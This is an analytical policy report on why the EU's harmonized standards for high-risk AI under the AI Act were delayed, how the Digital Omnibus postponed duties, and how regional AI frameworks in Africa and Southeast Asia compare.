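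*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026) compares a single organization's recent meetings and output with its own past record, and places it in a state of life, stagnation, change or decline. The next step is to find out what is holding the organization back. When political demand is weak, members will not authorize serious action, so more money will not help much. This problem often appears as regular meetings with few results. A new treaty will not help much when the problem is weak capacity, because members already want action but the organization lacks the staff or skills to carry it out.

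A stagnant organization may still be worth keeping. The body that administered American aid to Europe after the Second World War lost its main purpose in the 1950s, and in the middle of that decade it might have looked like a waste of money. But its members went on meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which took on economic policy, statistics and reviews of individual countries.

Unpaid contributions are the hardest evidence to interpret under this framework. A secretariat without money lacks capacity, but its members may have withheld the money because they do not want the work done. The order of events can help distinguish the two problems. If governments pay late only after a secretariat has repeatedly failed to deliver, poor performance may have caused the shortage. If they stop paying while it is still delivering, demand has probably weakened, unless a budget crisis at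 home explains the missed payments. An evaluator would need annual data on contributions, vacancies and output, preferably for each programme, because a government may value a regional laboratory but care little about the rest of the organization.

The ECOWAS customs project shows how hard it can be to identify causes even when the order of events is known. The secretariat's long failure to pay for the software looks like a sign of weak capacity. But the project recovered when a few interested governments got involved and EU money arrived at about the same time, so the case does not show whether either would have been enough alone.

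## Europe's attempt to write common AI standards

The EU has the money and staff that the ECOWAS secretariat lacked for its customs project, along with a binding law on AI and 40 years of practice turning legal requirements into technical standards. Still, by October 2026, a year and a half after the original deadline, only one standard for high-risk AI had legal effect.

### What the law requires and what the Commission ordered

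The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems and leaves most other systems alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex, which include hiring, education and law enforcement.

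The Act requires a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants to work out how the software could harm people and reduce those risks, check that its training data are suitable, and make the software keep a log. The firm must also explain the software to employers, let a person oversee it, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not specify how many past applications to test the software on, or how much more often it may wrongly reject women than men. Standards are supposed to help with questions like these.

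The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC are private organizations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. As with toys, a firm that follows an approved standard gets a presumption of conformity.

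### From the first request to the first standard

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that date, and the Commission replaced the request in June 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new deadline as August 2025, but slides from the committee's secretariat in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give it as August 2026. The committee had published none of the standards it needed for high-risk systems by August 2025, and only one by August 2026.

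In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked the committee to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also shortened the procedure. Normally, national bodies vote on a draft during a public enquiry, when anyone can comment through them, and then hold a second, formal vote. Under the new rules, a draft that wins the first vote can skip the second.

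The quality management standard was the first to reach an enquiry. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The draft then failed the national vote because too few members supported it and they represented too small a share of the population, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC revised the draft and announced the standard's publication on 31 July 2026. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had listed the standard in the EU's official journal, which gives the standard legal effect, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026).

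The other drafts were still in development in October 2026. The table gives the latest step for each, based on the ETUC newsletters, the German standards body DIN (2026) and a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

| Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published in July 2026, with legal effect from October |
| Risk management | Public enquiry in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
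| Logging, transparency, human oversight | One draft in February 2026, split into three by July |
| Accuracy and robustness | Draft due to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
| Datasets; bias | Two drafts due to go to the Commission by mid-June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Commission previewed a draft in late 2025; still in development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |

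Most of the standards therefore cannot meet the late 2026 target. The quality management standard was published six months after its enquiry ended and gained legal effect two and a half months later. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be published in May 2027 and take effect around the end of July. A positive vote could speed this up, and a Commission refusal would delay it.

### The Digital Omnibus

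The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, whether or not the standards were ready. The Act allows the European Commission to write "common specifications" in place of missing standards, but in February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance in the meantime and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

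The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Under the proposal, the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available, and no later than a set date for each group of systems. The final law sets fixed start dates instead.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
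|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the annex | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each state to run a regulatory sandbox, where firms test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

European Parliament Research says that the Council and Parliament adopted the law on 29 May 2026, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval a month later. Either way, it was only weeks before the August duties were due that firms learned for certain they would not apply. The law also added some prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

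Fixed dates are probably better than the original proposal, under which the duties would have waited for the standards. That would have given companies that disliked the duties a reason to slow down the committee. With a fixed date, a company that delays a standard risks having to comply without one. The EU has weakened this incentive by moving the dates once, since companies may expect it to do so again.

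### Why the standards were late

The committee's secretariat says the work is difficult partly because the subject is new, and calls the standards the first of their kind. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, for quality management, but concluded that it had a different purpose and used a different concept of risk. The committee had no model for its most important texts, whereas ASEAN's cosmetics regulators could copy an EU directive.

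The hazards are also hard to measure. The Commission's checklist for standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A compression test at 110 newtons easily meets those requirements. But the draft standard on risk management has to help a firm judge whether the remaining risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, and people who see the same test results can reasonably disagree about that.

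The order in which the drafts advanced gives this explanation some support. One committee handled them all under the same voting rules, so those rules cannot easily explain why the quality management draft was finished first. Companies have used quality management standards for decades, while standards for bias or human oversight in AI are new. But the committee may also have prioritized quality management, and even that standard came 15 months late.

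Late guidance from the EU probably explains much of the first missed deadline. The committee had 23 months to do the work, and the law was not final for the first 14. The Commission reviewed all the drafts together in February 2025, two months before they were due. It found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure, scope and fit with one another, which were too basic to fix in two months. However, Commission officials had attended the committee's meetings and advised on the law since work began. This kind of delay seems to have continued with the risk management draft. The committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope that still needed approval, and the German enquiry opened nine months later.

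The committee's size is another possible cause. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs a consortium that works on AI quality, describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes about working methods, participation and governance. Smith calls the committee the largest that anyone in the field has seen. The secretariat adds that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. This is awkward for the EU, which had encouraged wide participation and helped to pay for it.

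Consensus rules lengthened the delay but did not start it. The quality management draft reached its first national vote after the April 2025 deadline had passed, so voting cannot explain the early months of the delay. The vote failed, which led to about six months of further work. The experts in the working group had agreed unanimously, but their agreement was a poor guide to what the national bodies would accept. Consensus can also take time inside a working group, where members can ask for decisions to be reconsidered, but the public record does not show how much.

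### Company influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned summary of the group's research, says that 55 percent of 143 members represented companies or consultancies. The Commission replied that in the committee's survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The two figures could both be right if the group counted consultants as corporate and the survey counted them as independent. Only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered the survey.

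A corporate majority would be better evidence of what the standards will contain than of why they are late. Companies may welcome a delay that postpones their duties, but they also want standards because these make it much easier to show compliance. The Commission argues that industry has to be heavily involved because it has the technical knowledge and will use the standards. It also points out that an association of small businesses, not a technology giant, leads the working group on risk and quality management.

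The committee's minutes might show whether companies held up the work, but they are confidential. The Commission says it does not hold records of which organizations the experts work for. It also argues that releasing the papers behind the drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that the public has no overriding interest in seeing them because drafts have no legal effect. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* found that important questions about transparency remained open. In November the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

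### Whether speed weakens consensus

Some of the committee's experts objected to the October 2025 measures, and its chair wrote a plan to address their concerns. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the measures on the grounds that the working groups can still comment on each draft and that the public enquiry stays open to everyone. However, a text is easier to shape while it is being written than afterwards, and the small drafting group takes only people who are already active, which favours experts whose employers pay for their time. Slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026) show that trade unions told a meeting of committee officers in January 2026 that only "professional" standardizers could afford to take part. The unions also said they did not have 34 experts, one to work on each of the national bodies that hold the votes.

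Skipping the formal vote is the more serious risk, because the committee then leaves the comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the quality management draft had won its vote in January, CEN and CENELEC could have published it with 1,288 comments unanswered. The draft lost, so the committee had to deal with them first. The Commission can still refuse to list a bad standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object to one after it is listed. But these safeguards apply to a finished text, and refusing it would bring back the delay that the measures were meant to avoid.

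### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. These duties have applied since August 2025, yet by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. The experts finished in July 2025, less than a year after they started, and national standards bodies did not vote on the code.

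The code was much faster to write than the standards, but it has less legal force. It is voluntary, Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and companies that follow it do not get the presumption of conformity that only a harmonized standard can provide. Comparing their speed is also a little unfair to the standards committee, because only a few companies make the most advanced models, while firms in many industries make high-risk systems.

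Some of the code's terms are broad enough to need further explanation. One commitment requires a company to divide responsibility for severe risks among four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how companies should interpret this commitment and added a detailed checklist, so the quick route had postponed some of the drafting.

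Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to directly enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has begun to use its power to demand information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

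None of this required a finished standard, which suggests a regulator can start enforcing broad duties before the technical details are settled. But the Commission needs to be able to check the answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

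### How ready the national authorities are

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities are responsible for enforcing most of the high-risk rules. The Act's provisions on national governance have applied since August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the problems that the Digital Omnibus had to address included difficulty in setting up this governance and the missing standards. The extra year for sandboxes also suggests that some states were not ready. At a November 2026 meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate, member states were still comparing their experience of market surveillance and of enforcing the prohibitions.

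These rough signs show that preparations were incomplete across the EU, but not which states were behind or by how much. To measure that, an evaluator would need each authority's budget, technical staff numbers and count of systems examined, much as the East African studies counted each agency's medicine reviewers. Participation in standards work is a poor substitute for these figures. Luxembourg, one of the smallest EU members, has 28 delegates on its national AI standards commission, but they comment on draft standards rather than inspect AI systems.

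Missing standards are likely to hurt the least prepared authorities most. If the firm with the hiring software has followed a standard, an inspector can check its records against a published list of requirements. Without a standard, the inspector has to decide whether the firm's own bias testing method is good enough, which takes a specialist. But a standard can also make a small authority's work harder, because to act against a system that follows the standard, the authority must prove that the system still breaks the law.

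Central tools can reduce the burden. From December 2027, some users of high-risk systems must send their national authority a fundamental rights assessment. The Commission is preparing a template for these assessments and plans to turn it into an automated tool. This will make the assessments easier to write and compare, but each authority will still need someone who can tell when one is wrong. And because the software can cross borders as freely as toys, applicants in a country with a strong authority may depend on checks by a weak one.

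## Regional AI frameworks in Africa and Southeast Asia

The EU has a binding law on AI but few of the standards that firms need in order to comply with it. Regional bodies in Africa and Southeast Asia have only strategies, declarations and voluntary guides on AI, and half of the main texts are still drafts.

| Body or group | Text | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | Continental AI Strategy | Ministers endorsed it in July 2024 |
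| EAC | Declaration on AI | Ministers adopted it in April 2026 |
| EAC | AI Strategy 2026–2031 | Experts validated the draft; formal adoption is the next step |
| ECOWAS | Regional AI Governance Framework | Delegates resolved in January 2026 to develop one |
| COMESA | AI strategy, action plan and model policies | The secretariat consulted member states in 2026 |
| SADC | AI strategy and regulatory framework | Still in development in June 2026 |
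| Six Francophone West African states | Guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible AI | An advocacy group announced them in July 2026 |
| ASEAN | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | Ministers endorsed it in February 2024 |

Only the African Union strategy, the EAC declaration and the ASEAN guide have clearly been adopted, and none of them imposes legal duties on companies. It is too early to look for effects on the safety of AI systems, so the useful evidence is who wrote each text, what force it has and whether anyone has begun to apply it.

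### Strategies and drafts in Africa

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which covers 2025 to 2030, states that the Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed it at a session in Accra. Minimizing risks is one of five aims the OECD lists for the strategy, alongside maximizing benefits, building capabilities, stimulating investment and encouraging cooperation. The strategy does not bind states, so implementation depends on what each of them does at home.

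National AI strategies are the easiest sign to count, though a state can publish one without employing anyone who can test an AI system. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 of the African Union's 55 members as having a strategy by April 2026, although it also lists Lesotho, one of the 17, among the countries still working on theirs. Seven or eight of the 17 had one before 2024, so they cannot have been following the African Union's continental strategy. The pace has hardly changed since, with four countries in 2024 and five in 2025. The continental strategy may have improved the content of later national strategies, but there is no sign that it led many more states to write one.

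The EAC's ministers agreed to support national policies that align with a regional framework, as TechAfrica News (2026) reported, and called for a regional centre of excellence to coordinate policy, research and training. The regional strategy was unfinished when experts from all eight member states met in Kampala to validate it. Okitela, in *EAC regional validation meeting discusses AI strategy implementation*, writes that a council of the responsible ministers would then have to adopt the text. ITWeb's headline, *East Africa validates regional AI strategy*, is accurate but easy to mistake for news of adoption. Rwanda and Kenya already have national strategies, which they may have to revise once the regional one is final.

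ECOWAS is at an earlier stage. Delegates at a three-day dialogue in Lagos resolved to develop a regional framework, according to PRNigeria. In their communiqué, they called a common approach to AI governance the way to "maximize benefits while effectively mitigating potential risks", according to Biometric Update's *ECOWAS reflects on common approach to AI adoption governance*. The meeting also reminded member states to pay their dues, according to The Point's *ECOWAS adopts landmark digital roadmap at Lagos summit*. That reminder is a bad sign, given the long search for money to link the region's customs computers.

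West and Central African governments had already promised harmonized frameworks for cybersecurity, data governance and AI in a November 2025 statement published by the World Bank (2025). The statement includes numerical targets for other goals, such as training 20 million people in digital skills and keeping at least 40 percent of critical government data in regional data centres. It has none for the AI framework, so it would be hard to hold the governments to that promise.

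COMESA and SADC cover much of the same territory and are preparing much the same documents. COMESA plans a regional AI strategy, an action plan, and model policies and regulatory frameworks. Its officials held four-day consultations in Rwanda, Malawi and Kenya. An official quoted in COMESA's *Kenya Hosts Stakeholder Consultative Engagement on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called the consultations "the beginning of an inclusive process", and Waitathu's *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework* also describes the frameworks as still in development.

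COMESA's Council could issue a regulation that binds all 21 members, but the page for COMESA's AI programme, *Harnessing AI for Inclusive Digital Transformation*, instead lists regional strategies and model policy frameworks as the programme's tools. The secretariat wants texts that suit states at different levels of digital maturity. This is sensible when some members have no AI specialists, but each state will be free to change the model frameworks or not adopt them.

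SADC has been working on an AI framework for longer but has not finished it. It was already developing a model AI policy and regulatory framework in June 2025, according to SARDC's *Harnessing AI to strengthen SADC parliamentary effectiveness*, and its secretariat was still developing a strategy and framework a year later, according to ITWeb's *Southern Africa advances AI governance*. When the responsible ministers met in Bulawayo on 26 June 2026, they discussed using AI to improve infrastructure planning and public services, but SADC's official account (2026) does not mention them adopting any AI text.

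Meanwhile, the SADC Parliamentary Forum, which brings together 15 national parliaments, was finalizing a model AI law in 2025 as a benchmark for national legislation, Nyeve reported in *Sadc PF finalises Model Law on AI*. Two SADC institutions have therefore been drafting models for largely the same states.

### Whether six governments adopted the Francophone guidelines

The guidelines for Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mali and Senegal are harder to classify. The AI4D research programme said in *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework* that the countries had "just adopted" them. But *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the advocacy organization Niyel led the project and announced the guidelines on 6 July, alongside a UN meeting on AI. Canadian and British public funders supported the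 work.

The senior civil servants in charge of digital affairs in each country helped develop the text, along with researchers and technical experts, and Burkina Faso's digital minister publicly endorsed it. Senegal later presented the guidelines to other governments, and its summary in the ITU's *Guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence in French-speaking Africa* (2026) describes them as "co-developed" by the six governments with research and regional institutions. However, neither Senegal's summary nor AI4D's announcement cites a law, decree or cabinet decision. The guidelines are probably best described as a reference text that officials from six governments helped to write and that those governments may now use.

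That informality means Burkina Faso and Mali could still join their neighbours in writing guidelines, even though they have left ECOWAS and an ECOWAS regulation would no longer apply to them. The drawback is that guidelines add another layer of text. La Francophonie, the organization of French-speaking countries, has since held its first forum on digital governance, and *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum* (Whitehead, 2026) describes Francophone Africa as building a "fourth AI rulebook".

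Outside funders support most of this drafting. Germany's development agency supports the EAC strategy, and the World Bank has given COMESA $10 million for regional policy harmonization and knowledge sharing across its whole digital programme. The grant could pay for a good model policy, but member states may be slow to take over the costs when it ends, as they were in East Africa's medicines programme.

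### Eswatini, a state with several sets of AI texts

Eswatini belongs to the African Union, SADC and COMESA, and is not on the OECD's list of countries with a national AI strategy. In October 2026 its standards authority, ESWASA, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence with AICE Africa, which is to supply the AI expertise. The following texts apply to Eswatini or could soon apply to it.

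| Text | Force in Eswatini | Relation to the other texts |
|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy | Policy guidance only | Sets broad aims; complements any more detailed rule |
| SADC strategy and regulatory framework | None while in draft | Repeats COMESA's planned work |
| SADC Parliamentary Forum model law | None unless Eswatini passes its own version | Could supply legal wording for SADC's framework, or compete with it |
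| COMESA strategy and model policies | None while in draft | Repeats SADC's planned work |
| ISO standards that the new centre plans to use | Voluntary | Complement the regional texts with working methods |

These texts do not yet conflict, because none of them requires Eswatini to do anything specific. Where they overlap, they mostly repeat each other, but a small government still has to send people to both sets of meetings. Malawi is in the same position, and its technology minister, Shadric Namalomba, has taken part in both COMESA's consultation in Lilongwe and SADC's ministerial meeting in Zimbabwe.

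The detailed rules could conflict. Suppose a bank in Eswatini uses software to decide on loans. If SADC's final text required an outside test and COMESA's accepted the supplier's own, Eswatini could satisfy both by requiring the outside test. A difference in strictness is therefore manageable. It would be worse if each body accepted certificates only from its own list of laboratories, because the bank would then need two tests of the same software. SADC and COMESA already have this kind of conflict in their rules of origin.

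The new centre is more practical than any of the regional drafts, but it has barely started. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), it will begin with ESWASA's own operations, including an AI platform for standards information, certification and inspection. Training, services for industry and regional cooperation will follow. A proposed laboratory would test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. Certification cannot begin without validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation, and product laboratories in southern Africa have struggled to get the last two.

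The centre's choice of standards also limits what a certificate could prove. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. A bank could meet the first standard and still use a model that misreads loan applications in siSwati, so certifying the bank would not replace testing the model. The certificate also would not show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The standards still have a major benefit for Eswatini, because SADC and COMESA could both refer to them instead of writing rival methods.

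### Southeast Asia: a voluntary guide and a binding law

ASEAN's guide advises companies to set up internal oversight, assess the risk of each AI system and decide how closely a person should supervise it. For example, a hospital might have a doctor confirm every diagnosis, while a shop might let software recommend shoes without human review. ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI in 2025. The guide is voluntary for companies, and member states do not have to turn it into law.

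In 2025 ASEAN's leaders also backed a Malaysian plan for an ASEAN AI Safety Network. A network can compare test methods and pass on warnings without any new law. Its ability to do more will depend on whether members give it staff and money. The southern African medicines scheme managed with little money because national agencies lent it reviewers, but few ASEAN governments are likely to have AI testers to lend.

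Vietnam has gone much further than the guide. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and classifies systems by risk, as the EU's does. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must keep a contact point in Vietnam, and if the system needs a certificate before use, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorized representative there (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*).

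Two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. Vietnam went ahead, but the law gives systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. In December 2026, those systems still had at least three months left. The law is strong evidence of adoption, but it is too soon to judge its implementation.

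Other members are taking their own approaches. Malaysia's government plans to put an AI governance bill to parliament early in 2027. In September 2026, Indonesia had two presidential regulations awaiting signature, one on an AI roadmap and the other on AI ethics. Singapore's financial regulator reviewed how selected banks managed AI in 2024 and then published good practices for the industry. These include knowing what a bank's AI systems do, testing them before and after launch, and keeping records for inspectors.

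If these national rules diverge, the voluntary ASEAN guide will not make one state accept another's tests. A supplier that has tested its loan software in Singapore may have to test it again for Vietnam, even if it followed the guide in both countries. Members could agree in pairs to accept each other's tests, but covering all 11 states would take 55 agreements, and West Africa's experience with roaming gives little reason to expect that many.

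### What 327 documents can and cannot show

The largest study of such texts is *Pragmatic pluralism*, from the University of Cambridge. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) collected 327 official documents from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC and 71 from the G20 group of major economies. A large language model first sorted passages by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes and mapped how they connected. Checking the quotations would catch passages the model had misread, but not relevant ones it had missed.

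All four forums prioritised the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education and skills, gender equality and climate. Turobov and colleagues conclude that the forums agree on which problems to solve but differ on how to solve them. They call this "functional equivalence", because different tools can serve the same purpose. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, while the African Union wants datasets that represent African cultures.

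Few of these documents are binding. APEC and the G20 do not make binding rules, so their 143 documents, 44 percent of the total, are all non-binding. The total non-binding share must be much higher, because the collection includes press releases and leaders' statements from all four forums. The passages that Turobov and colleagues quote to show agreement on gender equality come from an APEC blog post, a joint statement by ASEAN and the United States, an African Union compact and a G20 action plan.

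Agreement on themes is also easy to reach, because a government gives up nothing by declaring that education matters. None of the ten themes specifically covers safety testing or incident reporting. Donors and consultants who work with several regional bodies may bring the same vocabulary to each, so similar wording does not show that governments reached the same view independently.

The study is least convincing when it draws conclusions about results from texts. Turobov and colleagues write that "the accountability outcomes converge", but they compared only commitments. An African Union promise of representative datasets is not evidence that anyone has collected the data. They also write that ASEAN "mandates" fairness safeguards, although elsewhere they describe its tools as voluntary. To study practice, a researcher would have to ask companies what they changed because of a guide and ask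 regulators how many systems they had examined or restricted. Asking the same questions in similar countries without a guide would help, since large companies may test their products for their own reasons.

### The case for guidance and the case against

Supporters of guidance see it as a sound alternative to law. Turobov and colleagues argue that identical laws are unnecessary if different systems can work together, and that laws written for formal companies overlook most of the world's workers. ASEAN alone has 117 million people in informal work. Turobov and colleagues also regard training and help from peers, rather than penalties, as the way to enforce rules where officials and firms lack skills, since a fine does little good if a hospital does not know how to test its software.

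A guide also has practical advantages over a binding rule. States can join without first hiring inspectors, so a guide can include states that a binding rule would drive out. Ministers can also revise it quickly when the technology changes. The EU legislated first and then had to postpone some duties, while Singapore's regulator looked at what banks were already doing before it published its guidance.

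Singapore's AI guidance works because banks have to deal with the regulator that wrote it, so it is limited evidence that regional guidance would work too. The regulator cannot fine a bank just for departing from the good practices, but it licenses and inspects banks and can count poor AI management against them when it assesses risk. ASEAN's secretariat has no comparable powers.

In *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, Sidney (2026) warns that Africa risks "governance without power". Many African states already regulate AI indirectly, through laws on data protection, automated decisions and public purchasing. Sidney thinks these laws are often well designed, but that foreign suppliers can ignore them because each market is small and the authorities have little capacity to audit. The African Union can bring governments together, but Sidney expects more influence to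 come from shared purchasing rules and joint bargaining with suppliers.

Functional equivalence also does not account for the cost of proving compliance. Like the toymaker with its two compression tests, an AI supplier may have to pay for two tests that protect people equally well until someone with legal authority recognizes them as equivalent. Training addresses only a lack of skill. A supplier that knows how to test its model but prefers to keep the results private needs a different kind of pressure.

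The objections apply more strongly to rules for AI developers than to rules for institutions that use AI. Kashyap points out that a regulator in Hanoi may struggle to reach a company in California but can easily reach the Vietnamese bank that chose its model. The bank can demand the supplier's test results, advance notice of updates and a right to suspend use, and it can test the model on local customers and in the local language. If the supplier refuses to disclose anything, the bank can test more, use the model for fewer tasks or do without it. A regional guide could standardize those contract terms, and national regulators could enforce them under existing laws. This would do less about dangers that arise before a bank buys the model, such as the model's ability to break into computer networks.

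### Trade agreements as a route to binding rules

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued in 2026 that trade agreements can make regional AI rules binding. A state that breaks a trade treaty risks losing benefits such as access to its partners' markets. Governments also know how to negotiate and ratify such treaties, so they would not need to create a new institution for AI.

ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement is the obvious candidate for a regional AI framework in Southeast Asia. Members announced in October 2025 that they had substantially concluded negotiations and planned to sign in 2026. The agreement will bind only the states that ratify it, and progress after signing may be slow, as it was with ASEAN's single window.

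The wording of an obligation matters more than the type of treaty. ASEAN's plan for the negotiations listed AI among the emerging topics on which members would cooperate. A state can meet a duty to cooperate by attending a meeting. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore signed with Chile and New Zealand in 2020, the parties promise only to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for trustworthy AI. Both fit the pattern Biffi calls deferred contracting. A duty to accept test reports from another member's accredited laboratory would be much easier to enforce, because an exporter could point to the report a state had refused.

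Trade agreements can also make it harder for governments to check AI products for safety. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that includes Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, generally bars governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of import or sale. The rule is meant to protect companies' secrets, but it could also prevent a regulator from inspecting an AI product's code before allowing it on the market. Negotiators who want a trade agreement to support AI safety would need to include an exception for safety checks.

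## How AI safety requirements differ from the earlier cases

AI safety rules cover both deployed applications and frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Deployed applications, such as a bank's loan software or a hospital's diagnostic tool, do a particular job in a particular place and resemble the products that regional bodies already regulate. Frontier models can do thousands of jobs, and their developers largely determine what they can do before anyone else has access.

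| | Roaming | Product standards | Customs | Medicines | AI applications | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulated firms** | In the region | Inside and outside | Mostly traders in the region | Often outside, but must register | Users inside, suppliers often outside | Mostly in the US and China |
| **Who gains** | Travellers | Consumers, exporters | Traders | Patients | People the system affects | Potential victims anywhere |
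| **Who pays** | Operators, treasuries | Firms that redesign or retest | Governments, donors | Agencies, donors, applicants | Suppliers and users | Developers, and users who wait for access |
| **Are breaches visible?** | Yes, on the bill | Usually, after a test | Delays are, poor checks are not | After an inspection or test | Sometimes, after an audit | Often only after harm |
| **Is measurement settled?** | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for time | Mostly | Partly | Not for many dangers |
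| **Speed of change** | Years | Years | Years | Years | Months | Months |
| **Does one weak state endanger the rest?** | Yes, through fraud | Where goods move freely | Yes, through diverted goods | Less, since each state decides | If others accept its certificates | Yes, but it may be outside the region |

### Where the developers are

Regulating foreign firms is nothing new, as Roche's applications to East African medicines agencies show. But a model can arrive without permission because people use it over the internet. If the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy it. In a single year, US companies produced 40 large foundation models, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*

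A region can control access to AI models and their use much better than it can control their development. This helps protect a patient from a bad diagnostic tool, but not a hospital from a hacker on another continent who uses a model the region has banned.

Even access to AI models depends partly on decisions made elsewhere. In June 2026, OpenAI confined the limited release of a new model to the United States, and Anthropic shut off all access to some of its models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal (*OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026). The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, Euronews reported in September (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

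A region's main leverage over a developer is the value of its market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of eight states is worth $2 million a year to a developer, and each requires its own safety test costing $3 million a year. The developer would lose money in every state, so it would stay out. If all eight accepted the same test, it would spend $3 million a year to reach a market worth $16 million, which is a strong argument for acting as a region. But if the region demanded changes to the model that cost $20 million a year, the developer would leave, and the region's hospitals and firms would lose access to the model.

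The EU has a much larger market, and its rules sometimes spread beyond it because companies apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. This is known as the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, explains that it requires a market that firms cannot easily abandon and a product that is expensive to supply in separate versions. AI may not meet the second condition. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk documents. But they also note that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

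Both points are probably right, but they apply to different duties. A small region has to ask for documents to get them, but it may benefit from a model's built-in safety measures without asking for them.

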